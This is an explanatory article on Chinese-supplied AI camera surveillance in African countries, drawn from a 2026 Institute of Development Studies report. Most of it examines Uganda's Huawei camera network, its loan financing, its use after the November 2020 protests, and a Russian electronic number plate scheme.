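# AI surveillance in Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique: the country cases in the 2026 Institute of Development Studies report

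## The 2026 report and how the camera systems work

A safe city system, which sellers also call a "smart city" system, combines street cameras, software that analyses their pictures, and a control room where officers, usually police, watch the results. At least 11 African governments, including those of Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and Mozambique, have bought such systems over roughly the past decade, mostly from Chinese companies and often with Chinese loans. The governments say the cameras help them fight crime and terrorism and run modern cities. Digital rights researchers object that the cameras also let a state follow its critics through the streets.

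*Smart city surveillance in Africa*, published by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) on 12 March 2026, is the widest survey of these purchases. The IDS is a research and teaching body in Brighton, England, and a partner of the University of Sussex. Besides the five countries above, the IDS report covers Algeria, Egypt, Mauritius, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe. It examines cameras in public places that recognise faces or number plates, and the analysis of their footage in central control rooms, often with AI. It does not cover phone tapping or spyware.

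### Who wrote the report, and from what evidence

Wairagala Wakabi and Tony Roberts edited the IDS report. Wakabi directs CIPESA, the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa, a digital rights organisation in Uganda. Roberts led the institute's 2023 study of the companies that sell surveillance technology to African governments. *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, describes both men as research fellows of the institute and names the Open Society Foundation as the funder. The institute's announcement, which the news agency Inter Press Service carried as *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), describes Roberts as an independent researcher and Wakabi as the head of CIPESA.

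Members of the African Digital Rights Network wrote the country studies, one for each of the 11 countries. The institute convenes the network, which has 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 African countries. Many of them campaign on the subject they study, and the institute itself called for the abolition of surveillance technologies that violate rights when it published its 2023 study. This advocacy is a reason to ask for evidence when a country study describes how the police used what they bought, though not a reason to doubt the contract prices.

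The researchers wrote about their own countries and drew on their experience there. Their findings suggest they also took costs from public accounts and searched court records for prosecutions that relied on camera footage. Both are sensible sources, but neither can show whose faces officers searched for. The institute's announcement doesn't mention how many people the researchers interviewed or whether any researcher entered a control room, so readers have to judge the claims about misuse country by country.

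### The total of US$2 billion

The institute estimated that the 11 governments had spent at least US$2 billion on surveillance to date. IPS reported the institute's four reasons for thinking the true figure is higher: governments often keep surveillance spending secret, the researchers found no cost figures for two of the 11 countries, the public accounts of the other nine were incomplete, and the study covered only 11 of Africa's 55 countries.

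The first three reasons concern the 11 countries themselves, and the missing figures could matter a good deal. The two countries without a cost are Algeria and Rwanda, according to a list drawn from the report in *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (Ozibo, 2026). Algeria has about 5,000 smart cameras, as many as Uganda, but the total includes nothing for them. The fourth reason concerns the continent as a whole and does not affect the total for the 11. Guinea, for example, signed a US$56 million agreement on 13 March 2026, the day after the report came out, according to ADF, a magazine of the US military's Africa Command.

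News outlets give slightly different totals. Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports more than US$2 billion, Ozibo reports at least US$2.1 billion, and Roberts told the magazine Jeune Afrique in May that the figure was "nearly $2 billion". Rounding explains only some of the difference. The nine country costs in Ozibo's list add up to US$1.93 billion, or US$214 million per country, but Ozibo quotes an average of US$240 million from the report, which would make the total US$2.16 billion. Either the list leaves out some US$230 million of spending or the average is based on a different count. The gap is about a tenth of the total, which doesn't change the overall picture but does mean the country figures are not exact.

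Nigeria (US$470 million) and Mauritius (US$456 million) account for nearly half of the listed spending. Kenya comes third with US$219 million.

The institute's footnote defines the US$2 billion as spending on facial recognition and car tracking in the 11 countries, regardless of supplier, although several outlets describe all of it as spending on Chinese-built technology. Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries, according to Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* in the South China Morning Post. But Ozibo also lists South Korea and Russia as suppliers to three countries each, the United Arab Emirates to two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan to one each. Chinese firms probably received most of the money, but the published totals do not list their share separately.

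Roberts told Jeune Afrique that the market across Africa could reach US$10 billion. He may have multiplied the US$2 billion for 11 countries by five to cover all 55. If so, the estimate is probably too high, because the 11 already include Nigeria, Egypt and Algeria, three of Africa's largest economies.

The institute's earlier study, *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts and Oladapo, 2023), offers a partial check. It used open-source data on Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, funded the study. Roberts and Oladapo set out to identify the main sellers and their home countries, not to list every contract. They sorted the technology into five types: internet interception, mobile phone interception, social media surveillance, biometric identification, and safe city systems. The five governments together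 spent at least US$1 billion a year on these technologies, according to the institute's *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens*.

The 2023 figure of US$1 billion a year in five countries includes spyware, interception and identity systems. The 2026 figure of US$2 billion over a decade in 11 countries covers only cameras in public space and related equipment, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The studies also differ slightly on Zambia, which both cover. *Safety and regulating risks*, an Institute of Development Studies summary of the earlier findings, puts Zambia's spending on safe city equipment at over US$250 million, while the 2026 list gives US$210 million. Spending to date cannot fall, so the two teams must have counted different contracts or different parts of the same ones.

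### From the camera to the command centre

The cameras film day and night in high definition and send their footage to servers over the internet, by cable or mobile network. The companies that sell the surveillance systems often supply the mobile network too. Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) reports that Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, account for around 70% of Africa's 4G infrastructure.

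Software on the servers, or sometimes in the camera itself, finds the face in the picture and turns it into a list of numbers, typically a few hundred. Engineers train the software so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. Facial recognition software compares that list with the lists for stored faces and scores how alike the faces are. Whoever runs the system sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a match. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people the police are looking for, but it also produces more false matches with people who resemble them.

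The watchlist is the set of faces for which the system raises an alert. The technology does not limit who can be on it. An officer can add a murder suspect, a missing child or the organiser of a march, and the software processes them all the same way.

If the pedestrian's face scores above the threshold against someone on the watchlist, an alert appears in the command centre, the room where officers watch the camera feeds. The alert usually shows the new picture beside the stored one, with the place and time. An officer then compares the two and decides whether to send a patrol. The law firm CMS's briefing *AI-Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa* (2026) describes cameras that send data on faces and vehicles, including their locations, to command centres in real time.

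Even if no alert appears, the servers keep the footage of the pedestrian for some weeks or months. In ADF's *Invasive Surveillance Tech Violates Africans' Freedoms* (2026), Heidi Swart, a journalist and researcher in South Africa, says that stored data from many cameras can give "an accurate map of a person's movements over time".

The last part of the system is the link to other databases. A camera network with only a watchlist can identify only the people on that list. Once the police connect it to the national identity register, they can in principle identify almost any adult who passes a camera. ADF lists identity registers, administrative files, driving licences and telephone records as databases that the software can compare with footage, and reports that Huawei and ZTE call the merged network a "city brain". Each link needs its own technical work and usually an agreement between two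 agencies, so a government that has both a camera network and an identity register may not have connected them.

The camera systems also use number plate recognition, which is simpler than face recognition. Software finds the plate in the picture, reads its characters, and logs them with the time and place. It then checks them against a list, such as one of stolen cars. Because it compares letters and digits, it doesn't have to judge likeness as it does with faces. Errors can still occur when dirt or glare makes an 8 look like a B, or when thieves copy the plate of another car of the same model. Even a correct reading identifies only the vehicle, so the police need the vehicle register to find the owner and further evidence to establish who was driving.

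Number plate logs deserve as much attention as facial recognition. Every car must carry a visible plate in a standard format, so a driver cannot avoid being logged by turning away from the camera or wearing a mask. A few dozen cameras on a city's main roads are enough to reconstruct most car journeys across it.

### Live matching and searches of old footage

Police can use facial recognition in two ways. Live matching compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with an existing watchlist, and is useful only if officers can act on an alert within minutes. A retrospective search starts from one picture, such as a frame from footage of a demonstration. Police either compare it with a register of named faces to learn who the person is, or search stored footage to learn where that person has been.

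With a retrospective search, police don't need a watchlist drawn up in advance. They can search for someone who only came to their interest a month after a march, as long as the footage still exists. How long footage is stored therefore matters as much as the number of cameras. In an interview for CIVICUS's *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, Wakabi described activists and journalists who stay away from protests for fear of later arrest. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" when people hold back from lawful speech or protest because someone may be watching. This can happen even if the software doesn't work, as long as people believe it does.

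It is therefore important to distinguish what a camera can do from what the police have shown it doing. Swart said of the cameras that "you can enable it with facial recognition". To do that, someone has to buy the matching software, provide enough computing power for thousands of video streams, load usable photographs and keep them up to date. The IDS report counts 35,542 smart cameras in ten countries (it has no number for Zimbabwe), but this figure doesn't show how many of them feed a face-matching system on a normal day.

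A contract that lists face-matching software shows that the government bought it. A police statement that officers found a named suspect through a face match, or a court file that includes the match, shows that police used it. An arrest after a protest does not by itself show use, because police could have identified the person through informers, phone records or pictures that protesters posted themselves.

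In its announcement, the institute described government critics in Zimbabwe who fear that facial recognition is being used against them. In the CIVICUS interview a few weeks later, Wakabi stated as fact that the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use it to suppress dissent. Both statements may be true, but Wakabi's needs much more proof than the institute's.

### How often facial recognition is wrong

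Even with a low error rate, most alerts can be wrong when few of the people scanned are wanted by the police. In a hypothetical example, a network scans 100,000 faces in a day, and 10 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of the people on the watchlist and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else.

| | People scanned | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 10 | 9 (90%) |
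| Not on the watchlist | 99,990 | about 100 (0.1%) |
| All | 100,000 | about 109 |

The software is right about 99.9% of innocent passers-by, but only 9 of its 109 alerts, about one in 12, point to a wanted person. If one wanted person passes that day instead of 10, the system still produces 100 false alerts, and the chance that a given alert is right falls below 1%. The harm depends on how officers respond. They lose some time if they treat an alert as a reason to look more closely, but they stop 100 innocent people a day if they treat it as an identification.

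Good software in good conditions performs better than the invented example. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published a test of the live system that police in London and South Wales were using. At the recommended threshold, the software detected 89% of the people on the watchlist. It falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, and about one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000. At those rates, the hundred false alerts in the example would fall to about 17 with the larger watchlist and about two with the smaller one.

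False matches rise roughly in proportion to the number of stored faces, because each extra face is another chance of a resemblance. If *f* is the chance that pictures of two different people count as a match, and *N* is the number of stored faces, one search yields about *N* × *f* false matches. When *f* is one in a million, a watchlist of 1,000 faces produces about one false match per thousand searches, while a national identity register of 20 million produces about 20 per search. A police force that connects its cameras to such a register gains a name for nearly everyone, but each search also returns many lookalikes unless the force raises the match threshold a great deal.

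Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 facial recognition algorithms in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). False matches were more common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia than among Eastern Europeans, who had the fewest, often by a factor of 10 to 100. Several algorithms from Chinese developers, however, did well on East Asian faces. The most likely explanation is that software does best on the kinds of faces its developers trained it on.

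Newer software has not removed the problem. In December 2025 the British government published the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software that police use to search their national photograph database. At one of the lower thresholds, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The threshold again has a large effect on these differences. In its 2023 test of the live system, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting, but more false matches of Black people at a lower setting.

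These tests used other products in other places, so they do not show the error rate in Kampala or Nairobi. If a supplier sets its match threshold using a mostly East Asian test group, the system may make many more false matches in an African city than the supplier advertises, and only a local test would reveal this. Nobody seems to have run one. Roberts said of the 11 countries that "in no country have we observed any effort to measure their effectiveness", as ADF reported, and the researchers found no compelling evidence that the cameras had reduced crime.

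### The loans behind the cameras

Few of these governments could easily pay for such a system from one year's budget, so many use tied loans, which must be spent on goods and services from the lender's country. Semafor reported the researchers' example of a typical deal, in which China Eximbank, a Chinese state bank that finances exports, lends a government US$250 million on cheaper terms than a commercial bank would offer. In return, the government buys cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE, also Chinese companies, builds and services. The government repays the bank over the following years.

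Rest of World quoted Wakabi and Roberts as writing that the loans are "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". According to Rest of World, the study also states that private Chinese banks provide the funds. But the typical lender, China Eximbank, is state-owned, and Wakabi himself referred to "state-linked banks" when speaking to CIVICUS. The lenders' ownership matters when judging whose policy the loans serve.

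Bulelani Jili, who studies China's technology exports at Georgetown University, told Jeune Afrique that China sells complete packages of loans, infrastructure, training and technical assistance. These packages appeal to borrowers because a ministry with no money and few engineers can have a working command centre within a few years. But a ministry that has accepted a tied loan cannot invite a Korean or French company to bid, so it has no competing offer to compare the price with. Wakabi added that the government continues to depend on the supplier for maintenance, system management and upgrades, and that parliaments rarely learn how the system works or who has access to the data. Contract prices also exclude interest on the loan, so a total based on contracts can understate what the public pays.

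Hicks (2022) reviewed the literature for the Institute of Development Studies in *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* and found no reports of the Chinese state pressuring countries to adopt surveillance technology. Some officials in the buying countries said they had not been pressured to choose Chinese companies. According to almost all the studies in the review, the quality of a country's government matters most in whether the technology becomes a tool of repression.

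## Uganda's national police camera network

Huawei supplied Uganda's police cameras, but the government borrowed most of the money from a British commercial bank rather than a Chinese state lender. The purchase followed the murder in March 2017 of Andrew Felix Kaweesi, the third most senior officer in the Ugandan police. Gunmen on motorbikes killed him and the two men travelling with him as he drove to work in Kampala, the capital. Within hours President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, ordered the immediate installation of cameras in all major towns and along the highways, according to the BBC's *Uganda to get security cameras after police death*.

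As head of police operations in Kampala, Kaweesi had overseen the frequent arrests of Kizza Besigye, then the main opposition leader. The BBC noted that critics had long accused the police of pursuing Museveni's opponents instead of criminals, and they soon made the same accusation about the cameras.

### From the murder to the contract

The plan for a camera network predated Kaweesi's murder. Uganda put up its first street cameras for a Commonwealth summit in 2007, along the route visiting leaders took, and police later added some in a few suburbs. Daily Monitor's *Museveni orders installation of CCTV cameras*, written before the murder, describes an earlier presidential order and talks with a Chinese company that had already lasted more than a year. Kale Kayihura, then police chief, said the national identity card database would support the cameras, so officials had identification in mind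 as well as recording years before they signed a contract. In his statement on the murder, quoted in New Vision's *Kaweesi murder*, Museveni said the government had kept postponing the project because roads and electricity came first.

The new order also had to wait for money. Daily Monitor's *CCTV cameras finally arrive* reports that Parliament voted 60 billion shillings (about US$16 million) for the first phase in May 2018. The government signed its contract with Huawei's Ugandan subsidiary on 28 May, according to PML Daily's *Parliament approves UGX389b loan for CCTV cameras* (2019). The Daily Monitor article also says that nothing happened until gunmen killed Ibrahim Abiriga, a member of parliament, in June. That can't be quite right, given the vote and the contract, though his death may have sped up the work. Installation began in Kampala on 15 July.

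The contract price was US$120.3 million. The better-known figure of US$126 million is the budget for the whole project. Parliament of Uganda's *Gov't to borrow US$104 million for cameras* breaks that budget down into a US$104 million loan from Standard Chartered and US$22 million from the government. The money was to pay for cameras, a main command centre, regional and mobile command centres, and communications equipment. The government planned to finish in 25 months, in two phases, starting with greater Kampala and then covering the rest of the country.

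### An expensive loan

Parliament approved the loan in April 2019, eleven months after the government signed the contract. By then Huawei had installed more than half of the Kampala cameras and, according to the Parliament of Uganda's *Parliament passes loan for CCTV network expansion*, the project had stalled for lack of funds. Members who disliked the loan's terms therefore could not reject it without leaving the network half built.

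Many of them did dislike the terms. The loan carried 8% interest over 12 years, with no principal due for the first three, and PML Daily also lists an insurance premium and several fees. The committee that examined the request warned that the loan was too expensive but still brought it to a vote. If Uganda borrowed the full US$104 million at the start, paid interest every year and repaid the principal in nine equal instalments, the interest would come to about US$67 million. The system would then cost the public roughly US$193 million before fees, about 50% more than the usual figure.

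Allan Ssewanyana, an opposition MP for part of Kampala, objected because about 400 of the cameras already on the streets did not work. He asked why Uganda should spend 12 years paying for more.

The loan also makes Uganda a poor example of the Chinese lending described earlier. The camera system is Chinese, but the government owes the money to a non-Chinese bank with no obvious interest in which company makes the cameras.

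### How many cameras there are

Published camera counts for Uganda range from about 1,300 to more than 5,000, mostly because they cover different dates and areas. In 2018 police planned 5,552 cameras for the whole country, including 3,233 for greater Kampala, Daily Monitor reported when the first 900 arrived. News agencies later rounded the Kampala figure to 3,200.

In April 2019 Mario Obiga Kania, a junior interior minister, updated Parliament on the project's progress. According to the parliamentary account of his speech, 1,726 cameras had been installed and 1,310 were working. PML Daily reported 1,756 installed and 446 waiting for a connection. The figure of 1,726 is probably an error, since 1,756 minus 446 is 1,310.

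The number of cameras had reached 1,940 by the time of a police briefing reported in Nile Post's *Police record success stories from CCTV cameras as installation works reach 60%*. In August 2019, Reuters reported about 2,500 in a story carried by BusinessLIVE as *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). That month, police said installation in the capital was about 85% complete, according to The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala*. That percentage would mean some 2,750 cameras.

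The 85% may well have measured building work. A police progress list in The Capital Times' *Kampala City Crimes On Rise As Police Install 2300 CCTV Cameras* shows 83% of the sites finished and 86% of the trenches dug, but 2,547 cameras installed, or 79% of the plan. Only 1,565 cameras were online, fewer than half of those planned. At the height of the foreign press coverage, then, about four in ten of the cameras installed on Kampala's streets were not yet sending pictures.

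The figure of 1,800 cameras sometimes given for Kampala most likely belongs to Nairobi. Huawei's website gave it for Nairobi, and several 2019 articles on Uganda repeated it as background. Techpoint Africa's *Ugandan government partners with Huawei to install CCTV systems across the country*, for example, has Nairobi's 1,800 in one paragraph and Kampala's 2,500 in the next, which makes them easy to confuse. Kampala must have passed 1,800 cameras in mid-2019, but none of the police counts gives that number.

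Flinders University's *The Peril of Smart Cities for Queer Rights in Africa* places more than 5,000 cameras in Kampala alone, but that is a national figure, well above anything the police planned for the city. The IDS report's count of about 5,000 for Uganda fits the national plan of 5,552, though it is so close that it may come from the plan rather than from a count of working cameras.

| Date | Area | Cameras | Source |
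|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Whole country | 5,552 planned | Daily Monitor |
| 2018 | Greater Kampala | 3,233 planned | Daily Monitor |
| April 2019 | Greater Kampala | 1,756 installed, 1,310 working | PML Daily, Parliament of Uganda |
| Mid-2019 (probable) | Greater Kampala | 1,940 installed | Nile Post |
| August 2019 | Greater Kampala | about 2,500 installed | BusinessLIVE |
| Later in 2019 (probable) | Greater Kampala | 2,547 installed, 1,565 online | The Capital Times |

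The second phase, for towns outside the capital, began in January 2020. A Quartz Africa article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), describes it as covering 2,319 municipalities and major towns. Uganda has far fewer than that, and 2,319 is exactly 5,552 minus 3,233, so the number must refer to the cameras left for the rest of the country, or to the places where they would stand.

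The Ugandan broadcaster NBS reported in *Police To Install CCTV Cameras In Major Towns* (2020) that police had chosen over 2,300 places and would install "18 number plate and facial recognition cameras" there. Eighteen at every place would make more than 41,000 cameras, far beyond the budget, so the sentence more likely means that 18 of the new cameras were specialised models for reading plates or faces and the rest were ordinary ones. If that is right, few of the cameras outside Kampala can be called "smart". Police could still run footage from an ordinary camera through matching software afterwards if the picture was sharp enough.

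By March 2025 the network reached all 19 police divisions of greater Kampala and all the country's municipalities, according to Parliament of Uganda's *Police to roll out phase III of national CCTV system*. Police wanted a third phase with body cameras for officers, a larger data centre and more cameras to cover blind spots. David Muhoozi, a junior interior minister, told lawmakers that the first two phases were performing at 85% to 95% on average, Kampala Post (2025) reported. It isn't clear whether he meant the share of cameras that worked.

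### The police case for the cameras

The police had good reason to want better evidence. Only 15 of the 1,068 murders recorded in 2015 had led to prosecutions, according to a Daily Monitor report that the BBC cited. The force had few forensic specialists, so detectives relied mostly on witnesses. Charles Twine, a spokesman for the criminal investigations department, told Reuters he hoped footage would show investigators who had committed a crime, what route they took and what tools they used. The route could be especially useful in investigating killings by gunmen who escape on motorcycles.

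The government also promised savings. Obiga Kania told Parliament that police handled about 100,000 cases a year at a cost of at least 5 million shillings each, and that cameras would bring the cost down to 2 million. He put the total saving at 200 billion shillings a year, or about US$53 million. (His own numbers give 300 billion, but only if footage helps in every case.)

In March 2025, Muhoozi said that since 2018 the police had used the system to manage 42,417 "operational and intelligence-led incidents" and had thoroughly investigated 6,688 cases with its footage. Those cases come to about 1,000 a year, or 1% of the annual caseload that Obiga Kania estimated. If each case saved 3 million shillings, the cameras would have saved some 20 billion shillings in more than six years, a tenth of what the government had promised for each year.

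Cost is a narrow test, since a solved murder is worth more than the detectives' time. But the figures count cases investigated, which may include some where detectives found nothing in the footage, so the number of convictions would be a better measure of what the cameras achieve. The 42,417 incidents, about 18 a day across the country, are even harder to interpret because they could include anything from armed robberies to traffic jams.

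Other accounts describe the system's failures in daily use. Museveni argued in 2017 that the cameras would let security staff see crimes as they happened and react at once. Daily Monitor's *Rise in crime worries Ugandans* reports that officers in the control rooms sometimes miss an incident, or see it and send a team that arrives after the suspects have fled. Police technicians blamed dust and bad weather for poor pictures. Museveni received briefings that the cameras worked properly only by day, according to KFM's *Museveni seeks answers on non-functional street cameras*.

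Herbert Karugaba, a former Ugandan police investigator who later worked on war crimes for the United Nations, thought from the start that the money would do more good spent on people. Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei* reported that he called the system "money down the drain" because what mattered was the quality of the officers. The article gives an example from 2016, when the Human Rights Awareness and Promotion Forum, a Ugandan legal aid group, gave the police footage from its own cameras. After months of investigation, the police told the group that they had lost the file.

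At least one research project has tried to measure the cameras' effect on crime. *Effect of Police Closed Circuit Television Surveillance on Urban Crime and Violence*, published by EGAP, a network of political scientists, compares Kampala with the Jinja region in 2018 and again in 2020 and 2021, treating Jinja as having no cameras. It reports that the cameras dramatically improved investigations. The design has two serious weaknesses. The government's second phase, which began in January 2020, included Jinja, so the comparison area may have had cameras for part of the period. Uganda was also under pandemic restrictions in 2020 and 2021, which changed crime everywhere, probably most in the capital. In addition, the finding on investigations is worded much like the government's 2018 request for the loan, so it may rest on what the police said about their own system.

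### The arrests after the November 2020 protests

On 18 November 2020 police arrested Robert Kyagulanyi, a singer and presidential candidate better known as Bobi Wine, and accused him of breaking pandemic rules at a campaign stop. Protests and riots broke out in Kampala and other towns, and over about two days security forces shot dead dozens of people.

The authorities quickly said they would use the cameras. Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) reports that police were searching the recordings for people who had burned tyres in the road, looted shops or undressed women wearing yellow, the ruling party's colour. It adds that protesters already in custody were helping police identify their accomplices, so police had at least one way to name people on the recordings without software.

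Only one published arrest figure refers directly to cameras. The Independent's *Forty captured on CCTV cameras arrested for attacks on police officers* reports that security teams reviewed footage, then traced and arrested 40 people suspected of attacking police. One was a man filmed hitting a police officer with a hammer. By then security agencies had arrested at least 577 people, so the 40 were about 7% of the total.

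The number of arrests kept rising. On Sunday 22 November the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, put it at 836, with 362 people charged. A week later Museveni cited 1,014 arrests and 843 people charged. According to the Daily Monitor's *Govt probe report on November riots leaks*, a police report of 5 December put the number charged at 901.

Enanga's briefing is the strongest public evidence that Ugandan police have used facial recognition on protesters. According to New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*, he said detectives were using public and private cameras, "licence plate readers and facial recognition" to identify protesters and looters. As a police spokesman, Enanga had some reason to exaggerate what the technology can do, because the claim may frighten people away from the next protest. But he was describing a current investigation, so it is reasonable to believe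 that detectives at least tried the software.

Enanga did not say how many people police found using facial recognition. The Independent's account of the 40 arrests mentions a red jumper and a green T-shirt, which would fit officers watching the video and recognising clothes. Quartz Africa wrote that the cameras had helped police track down "some of" the 836 suspects. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses*, which summarises the Quartz article, mistakenly reports that police confirmed using images from the system to track down more than 836 people. The documented figure is 40 arrests from camera footage, with no figure for facial recognition.

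Technical problems may also have limited the facial recognition software. When the first cameras arrived in 2018, specialists told Daily Monitor that the national identity register held only front-facing photos, while street cameras mostly capture faces from the side. Good software can handle a moderate angle but is much less accurate on a full profile. At the end of 2020, the authorities were still planning to link the cameras with other agencies, including the tax authority and the immigration department.

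Museveni praised the system on Twitter at the time and said it had 83 monitoring centres, 522 operators and 50 commanders. The cameras also covered streets where security forces had fired on people. The police report of 5 December listed 54 deaths, 29 of them shootings in Kampala. It described only 11 of the dead as rioters and attributed 42 deaths to stray bullets. When journalists asked Enanga whether police had arrested any of the officers who shot unarmed civilians, he avoided the question. Twine later told Daily Monitor that a death from a stray bullet could lead to compensation but not to prosecution. The police announced within days that they were searching the footage for protesters, but they do not seem to have announced a similar search for the men who fired.

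### Monitoring of activists, and the 2026 election

Opposition politicians had expected the government to use the cameras against them. "The CCTV project is just a tool to track us," Ingrid Turinawe of the Forum for Democratic Change, then the largest opposition party, told Reuters in 2019, as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. A year earlier, when Uganda had no data protection law, the Ugandan privacy group Unwanted Witness had warned that the government could use the data to harass its critics.

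The IDS report's findings on Uganda go beyond the events of November 2020. Wakabi told CIVICUS that the authorities use the system to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders, protesters and other critics, "even after protests have ended". The finding that police identify protesters afterwards has good support, because police said they were doing this in 2020. Monitoring an activist for weeks is a different operation, and Wakabi did not describe anyone whom police had followed in this way. The police statements from 2020 concern people suspected of violence on particular days.

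Quartz Africa reported a similar claim from Ugandan and international rights groups that security agencies had used the cameras since 2019 to watch rallies and other events of Museveni's opponents. The claim is easy to believe, because an officer in a control room could do this with a camera near the rally and without facial recognition.

Uganda voted again in January 2026. Months earlier, Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance* reported fears that the state would use its surveillance systems against activists and journalists during the campaign. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* found that state surveillance "continued to expand significantly" in 2025, amid a violent crackdown on the opposition. The cameras may have played a large role in the campaign, but the public evidence so far consists of warnings, and neither source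 describes an arrest in which a camera match played a part. There also seems to be no police statement about this election comparable to Enanga's in 2020.

### The Wall Street Journal's report on intercepted messages

In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials read Bobi Wine's private messages. This is the best-known allegation about Huawei in Uganda, but it does not involve street cameras. Kaieteur News (2019), a newspaper in Guyana, reprinted the article.

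According to the Journal, a unit of six intelligence officers at police headquarters in Kampala had orders in 2018 to intercept his encrypted communications. They spent days trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware but failed, so they asked the Huawei staff who worked in their offices for help. "The Huawei technicians worked for two days and helped us puncture through," a senior officer said. With access to a WhatsApp group named after his band, the authorities stopped the street rallies he was planning and arrested him and dozens of his supporters.

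The reporters alleged that several Huawei employees had helped a customer use spyware. They relied on Ugandan security officials and on internal police documents that named the engineers. They found no evidence that the Chinese government had spied through Huawei in Africa, that Huawei's executives in China had known of the operation, or that any special feature of Huawei's network had made it possible.

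Huawei completely denied the allegation, saying that it had never engaged in hacking, that an internal investigation had cleared its employees, and that it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. Its lawyer then wrote to the Journal to complain of false statements, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. Museveni's spokesman, Don Wanyama, called the claim totally false and asked why anyone would spy on Bobi Wine. The Chinese embassy called the report fake news, and Bobi Wine said it did not surprise him, according to SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents*.

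The Ugandan denials were not entirely consistent. Another government spokesman, Ofwono Opondo, confirmed to the Journal that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies on national security. He declined to discuss interception, but he too denied that the government was targeting Bobi Wine. Outsiders can't settle who is right. The named engineers and the police documents make the report hard to dismiss, but the Journal did not publish the documents.

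Many later accounts confuse the spyware, which takes messages from a phone, with the street cameras, which Huawei had only begun to install in Kampala in 2018. The Flinders University article, for example, claims that the government used the camera system itself to hack opposition leaders' communications, which the Journal never reported. The confusion began early, because within about two weeks of the Journal's article the police confirmed that Huawei was installing cameras with facial recognition across the country. At the same time, Enanga denied that the police used Huawei's technology to monitor the opposition, according to Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology*.

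The only real link between the cameras and spyware is a 2017 visit to Algiers, where, the Journal reported, Ugandan security officials studied a video surveillance system with centres for monitoring the internet. One of them said the talks there covered "hacking individuals in the opposition who can threaten national security", as SecurityWeek related. At least some of the officials who wanted cameras were evidently also interested in spyware. This is relevant to their intentions, but it is little evidence of how the cameras were later used.

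### The Russian number plate scheme

Uganda's second tracking system uses electronic number plates. Museveni proposed them after the killings by gunmen on motorcycles, so that police could find the owner of any vehicle seen at a crime scene, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023). On 23 July 2021 the ministries of security and transport signed a ten-year agreement with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for an Intelligent Transport Monitoring System. Every vehicle and motorcycle would get a plate containing a machine-readable chip, according to Daily Monitor's *Car tracking deal runs into trouble*.

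The government awarded the contract without an open tender. Daily Monitor's *Firm behind Uganda digital car plates linked to Russian military* also reports that the company set up a Ugandan subsidiary, Virtus Global Security, five months after signing. In Sanyu FM's *New Number Plate Company Refutes Reports of Data Privacy Violation*, the subsidiary's managing director, Damir Makhmutov, says the system is for road safety and police investigations, not for tracking private citizens. This is a weak assurance, since a system that can trace a suspect's car can trace anyone's. The subsidiary calls its scheme the "Safe City Project", a name Huawei uses for the cameras, so older articles about "safe city" tracking in Uganda could refer to either.

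Vehicle tracking in Uganda predates the Russian plates. Police said in 2018 that the Huawei cameras could read ordinary plates, and Enanga mentioned plate readers in November 2020, eight months before the Russian agreement. Chips can make tracking more reliable, because a reader can still identify a plate that is dirty or hard to see. But they help only if most vehicles carry them, and the company has had trouble getting the plates onto cars.

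In late September 2026 Makhmutov admitted to a parliamentary committee that installation was behind schedule, and blamed wars that had disrupted deliveries (Ochwo, 2026, *Russian firm defends digital plate delays, pledges 1,500 daily installations*). A year earlier, the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism, had described the scheme as a powerful new tool of state surveillance. That may describe its purpose fairly, but it overstates what a late and incomplete system could do.

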